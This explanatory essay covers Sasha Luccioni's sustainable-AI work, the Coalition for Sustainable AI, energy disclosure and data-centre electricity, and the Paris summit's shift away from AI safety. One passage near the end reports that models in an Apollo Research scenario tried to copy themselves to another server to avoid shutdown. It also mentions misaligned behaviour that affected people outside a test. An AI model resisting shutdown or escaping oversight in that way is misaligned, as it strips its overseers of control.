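*Within Bounds* supports Luccioni's call for transparency but calls it "not a silver bullet" and says affected communities should have a say before anyone builds a data centre. The disagreement is mainly about whether disclosure or limits should come first. Starting with disclosure makes it easier to set sensible limits later, but companies keep building while everyone waits for the data, and a data centre may run for decades. Inria and Luccioni's volunteer group, Climate Change AI, supported both approaches by signing *Within Bounds* and joining the Coalition.

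### What the Coalition did next

The Coalition grew quickly and now has about 220 members and 23 supporting countries and international organisations, according to its presentation for new members (Coalition for Sustainable AI, 2026). It is still an informal network without legal status, and it is free to join. It runs events, keeps a directory of members and publishes an online list of 41 projects that use AI to help the environment and 25 that aim to make AI itself greener.

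The evidence for the first kind of project is often thin. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined prominent corporate claims about AI's climate benefits and found that 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims concerned older, narrower kinds of AI rather than chatbots. The report comes from campaigners against fossil fuels, but it draws the same distinction that Luccioni drew on France 24.

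The subject did stay on the diplomatic agenda, which was one of the aims of the Coalition for Sustainable AI. In December 2025 the UN Environment Assembly adopted what the Coalition describes as the first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment. Kenya, a founding supporter of the Coalition, had proposed it. The Coalition and the three standards bodies published a second version of their roadmap at the next summit, in New Delhi.

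The declaration from the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi stresses the importance of energy-efficient AI and recognises voluntary principles for it. Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, including the United States and the United Kingdom. It links efficiency to cheaper AI that more people can use, without mentioning climate or emissions. Governments probably find this case easier to agree on.

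Companies can also make a business case for efficiency. According to Digital Watch's *Smaller Footprint Bigger Impact Building Sustainable AI for the Future* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in New Delhi that being an AI company was becoming "being a utility company". With thin margins and scarce energy, the most efficient firms would have an advantage. This advantage is a good reason to expect lower energy use per request without regulation, but the rebound effect could still increase total use. According to Swissinfo's *AI giants accused of hiding environmental footprint*, Luccioni thought in mid-2025 that this was already happening because people were putting AI everywhere.

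The most practical result from New Delhi was the Resilient AI Challenge, which France, India, UNESCO and the Coalition launched on 20 February 2026. Contestants had to compress an existing model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Resilient AI Challenge* page lists three starting models: Voxtral Realtime from Mistral for speech, Gemma 4 from Google for images, and Sarvam-30b from the Indian company Sarvam for text.

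The organisers measured every entry on identical hardware. The winner was the most energy-efficient model that met a set level of accuracy. This rule is clearer than the one published for the Frugal AI Challenge a year earlier, and the accuracy requirement stops a team from winning with a very small model that does the job badly.

Teams from an Indian military engineering college, two Chinese institutions and the French consultancy Wavestone won the challenge in July. Wavestone (2026) reports that it cut "resource consumption" by 45% while maintaining performance. Anyone could enter, but developers did not have to adopt the results.

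### Disclosure and electricity use since the summit

Voluntary disclosure had not gone well by May 2025, when 84% of the traffic that Luccioni and her colleagues examined went to models with no environmental disclosure. She told Swissinfo she was worried that companies were becoming less open as more people used AI.

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a ChatGPT request used about 0.34 watt-hours. Luccioni objected that nobody could verify the number and that, even if it were correct, billions of requests a day would add up to colossal consumption. At 0.34 watt-hours each, a billion requests use 340 megawatt-hours, so a service handling that many each day would use more electricity in a day and a half than training BLOOM did.

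Google has also published an energy figure for Gemini, but as of September 2026 the leading developers had still not published comparisons of their own models, according to Heatmap News. A few months earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on AI companies to release information about their carbon pollution and their water and land use, according to St. John's *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (2026).

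Governments came a little closer to asking for this information in November 2026. Gibson (2026) reported in *COP31 rallies for sustainable AI development* that the Turkish presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference, had launched a pledge on AI with the International Telecommunication Union. In the annex to the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, countries can tick boxes, one of which commits them to "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI providers. Luccioni had wanted legislation, but the pledge's aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations", so even countries that tick the box take on no legal duty.

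Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In mid-2025, it had projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030.

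At least one forecast appears to have been too high. *Within Bounds* quoted an earlier IEA forecast that data centres could use more than 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2026. That now looks about four years too early, though the earlier and later forecasts may not count exactly the same things.

Electricity demand from AI-focused data centres is growing much faster than the total. The COP31 pledge cites an IEA figure of 50% growth in their electricity use in 2025 alone. If they all cut their use by 45%, the saving Wavestone reported for its model, growth at that rate would cancel the gain in about a year and a half.

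## How did Luccioni's priorities fit the move from "safety" to "action"?

The organisers of the Paris summit put AI's environmental impact on the agenda and gave less space to safety, the subject that had started the series. At Bletchley Park, governments had warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems keeping AI models under human control, as MacCarthy (2025) recounts in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. In Paris, safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, said beforehand that there was no evidence of a risk that AI would escape human control. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

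The meeting was also much bigger. Britain had limited Bletchley Park to 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS thought the larger size helped France attract investment but made agreement harder. Safety still got some attention. The final statement calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of control. But the official programme did not follow up on the promise companies had made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Many had done so, but none presented its framework there.

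US Vice President JD Vance told the leaders that "handwringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology and criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*.

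### What Luccioni had said about future risks

Luccioni did not comment on this change in her France 24 interview. Her remarks below on the underlying question come from other occasions and are not about the Paris summit.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Luccioni told Vice that the letter was misdirection because it drew attention to hypothetical powers and away from existing harms. She suggested requiring more transparency about training data, or passing laws on where and when people may use language models.

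Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, Luccioni called the statement "a misdirection of public attention away from what matters". She thought it helped companies like OpenAI avoid questions about consent for data, the legality of their systems and the false information they produce. Her suspicion applies better to the company heads who signed than to the academics, and a warning that is convenient for a company can still be correct.

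She gave a fuller version in a TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, which TED put on YouTube in November 2023. A stranger had emailed her to say that her work would end humanity. Luccioni answered that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, but that AI is already adding to climate change, using artists' work without consent and discriminating against whole communities. "So instead of focusing on some future existential risks," she said, people should discuss current impacts and build tools to measure and reduce them.

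Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, so not knowing the future is a weak reason to set a risk aside. Luccioni makes a better, practical argument that researchers can already measure present harms, and that measuring them makes it possible to reduce them. She also joked that tracking AI's impacts might make future models "less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into". The joke has a serious point, because people worried about extinction also want companies to disclose more.

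Luccioni was still stressing accountability in August 2026, when she gave a talk in Hawaii. In Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026), she says that "the real danger is the lack of corporate accountability", though she was talking about AI and the arts, not comparing this danger with extinction. She also accused technology companies of using non-disclosure agreements to hide from local communities how much water and power their data centres would use.

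### The argument against ever larger models

The paper Luccioni mentioned on France 24 has more evidence than her interviews do. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024) argue that AI researchers have become too attached to scale. They accept that scale is sometimes useful but object that pursuing it raises energy use, makes systems harder to check and concentrates power in the few firms that can afford it. They revised the paper in March 2025, after the summit, and published it that year at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

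They begin by questioning whether size makes models good. They plotted performance against memory or running time for six kinds of task, including outlining organs in medical scans and detecting objects in pictures, and found that performance gains level off. In research on predicting seizures after epilepsy surgery, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as deep learning. A robot that could serve dishes used an image model with 11 million parameters, about 16,000 times smaller than BLOOM.

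The newer Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters, an example Dubach takes from a paper by the researcher Sara Hooker in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. The comparison shows that better methods can make up for a model's smaller size, but developers can use better methods in large models too.

This part of the argument is convincing for narrow tasks with a clear goal but weaker for general-purpose systems. A curve may flatten because the test has a maximum score, even if larger models are still improving at things the test doesn't cover. The paper also calls general intelligence an "unattainable" goal, with little argument. This is now its least persuasive claim, because general-purpose models have since improved across so many fields.

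**Energy.** The paper estimates that the size of large models was doubling every five months, while the price of computer memory had hardly changed in a decade. It also argues that a popular chatbot's answers use more energy than its training within a few weeks. That depends on how much people use it. Suppose that ten million people a day each make ten requests, at the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's Sam Altman later gave for ChatGPT:

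10,000,000 × 10 × 0.34 watt-hours = 34 megawatt-hours a day

At that rate, the service would use more energy than BLOOM's training, which took 433 megawatt-hours, in about 13 days. With one request per person, it would take about four months, and longer for a model that needed more energy to train. So the claim is plausible for a busy service but isn't true of every model.

Total emissions are harder to judge. The paper estimates that all data centres account for 1 to 1.3% of world electricity demand and about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, but says AI's share is difficult to separate. Sandle (2026), reporting on a University of Waterloo study in *AI's climate cost may be smaller than we think*, concludes that AI's contribution may be far smaller than many commentators assume, though he expects demand to grow. Even a small share of global emissions is worth measuring and reducing,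 but it makes climate damage alone a weak reason to stop building large models.

The authors' preferred alternative, models that run on "widely-available hardware", would not always save energy either. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) finds that running a model at home usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre. Running a small model on a laptop gives the user independence from large companies, but whether it also saves energy depends on how much smaller the model is.

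Varoquaux and his co-authors are cautious about efficiency because of the rebound effect, in which efficiency gains can lead to greater overall use. Their example is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, which showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This might have made AI research cheap, but researchers went on to use far more graphics chips.

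**Bias.** Larger models need more training data, and nobody can check all of it. The paper cites research on LAION, a family of image datasets, which found that the larger sets contained disproportionately more problematic content. Several hosts took the datasets down after a researcher reported that they included child sexual abuse material. This is good evidence about dataset size but weaker evidence about model size. Secrecy is a separate obstacle to checking, since outsiders can study BLOOM, a large open model, but not a small closed one.

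The evidence is best on power. One of Nvidia's H100 chips cost up to $40,000, and training a large model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Three cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and AI start-ups spend much of their capital renting computers from cloud companies. As requests get cheaper, more people can use large models, but they still have no say in how companies build the models. The paper's example is OpenAI, which softened its ban on military uses in 2024 without consulting the public.

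None of this requires researchers to give up large models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sensibly concludes from the paper that scaling need not be the default, but that people should not always discourage it either. Varoquaux and his co-authors mostly ask scientists to change their research habits by reporting energy use, comparing large systems with simpler ones, and no longer demanding that colleagues run ever more expensive experiments.

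The revised paper also takes future dangers more seriously than Luccioni did in 2023. It says some risks are "more speculative given today's systems" but "are to be considered" in case AI becomes much more powerful. It adds that all these risks are worse when only a few organisations control the largest systems, because this weakens checks and balances. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, cites the paper and goes further, arguing that blind belief in scaling contributes to safety hazards as well as environmental damage.

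The two camps have some common ground, since a limit on the largest training runs would also limit their energy use. But they might disagree about where to set that limit. The 2023 US executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act both treated larger models as more dangerous, and Luccioni and her co-authors cite this as another case of people assuming that larger models are more powerful.

### What the change did for the environment

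The move to "action" made more room for sustainable AI, Luccioni's subject. If the summit had kept to catastrophic risks, France would have had less reason to launch the Coalition for Sustainable AI there. Margaret Mitchell, Luccioni's colleague at Hugging Face, said before the summit that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns. Luccioni hoped the Coalition would lead to more transparency.

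It is hard to show that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to another. Disclosure of models' energy use peaked in 2022 and then fell, just as talk of extinction became common. This fits Luccioni's complaint, but it also coincided with fierce commercial competition after ChatGPT's release, which is a more direct reason for companies to keep secrets.

"Action" mostly meant building AI faster and regulating it less. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders at private meetings were more interested in getting massive data centres in their countries than in discussing safety. Vance was telling Europeans to legislate less, while Luccioni wanted legislation to make companies disclose more. The United States dismissed safety more openly than any other government, but it did not support Luccioni's cause either. It reportedly disliked the final statement's references to the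 environment, as well as its emphasis on inclusivity and multilateralism, according to CSIS.

People who worked on other present harms were also disappointed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, said the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He thought "action" should include repairing existing harms, as Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique says in the same article that words like "sustainable" mean nothing unless the signatories agree on a definition.

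### The dispute over future dangers

Several prominent people in AI thought the summit had neglected the most important subject, safety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, wrote that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency because the technology was progressing so fast. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the process begun at Bletchley Park had been "guillotined".

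MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was pleased. He considers existential risk a distraction from serious dangers that are already foreseeable, such as AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. He still wants public institutes to test models, and he would regret it if they paid less attention to bias. But he doesn't mention energy or climate among the risks that deserve attention, so the environment might not benefit even if governments took his advice.

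The word "speculative" has also become harder to defend. In December 2024, two months before the summit, Apollo Research reported that leading models tried to copy themselves to another server in a fictional scenario that threatened them with shutdown. By October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was investigating misaligned behaviour that had affected people outside a test. Models acting against their developers' intentions are therefore a present problem, of the kind Luccioni said deserved attention, though this doesn't show that extinction is likely.

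Groups can work on present harms without dismissing later ones. AlgorithmWatch takes this position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It concentrates on current problems and objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives, but says it takes long-term risks seriously. In a Guardian column about the summit, Alexander Hurst placed the AI Energy Score within a split between experts on future dangers and experts on present ones. He quoted the AI policy researcher Sacha Alanoca, who argued for addressing both.

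In RUSI's commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggest splitting future summits into two tracks so that the subjects don't compete for time. One would cover governing the most advanced models, and the other, with more participants, would cover using AI in the public interest. Luccioni's work would not fit neatly into either track, though, because she most wants to measure the energy use of advanced closed models.

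Safety researchers had already gained some access to those models. In late 2024 the British and American safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. If developers had also agreed to energy measurements, Luccioni would have had less need to estimate.
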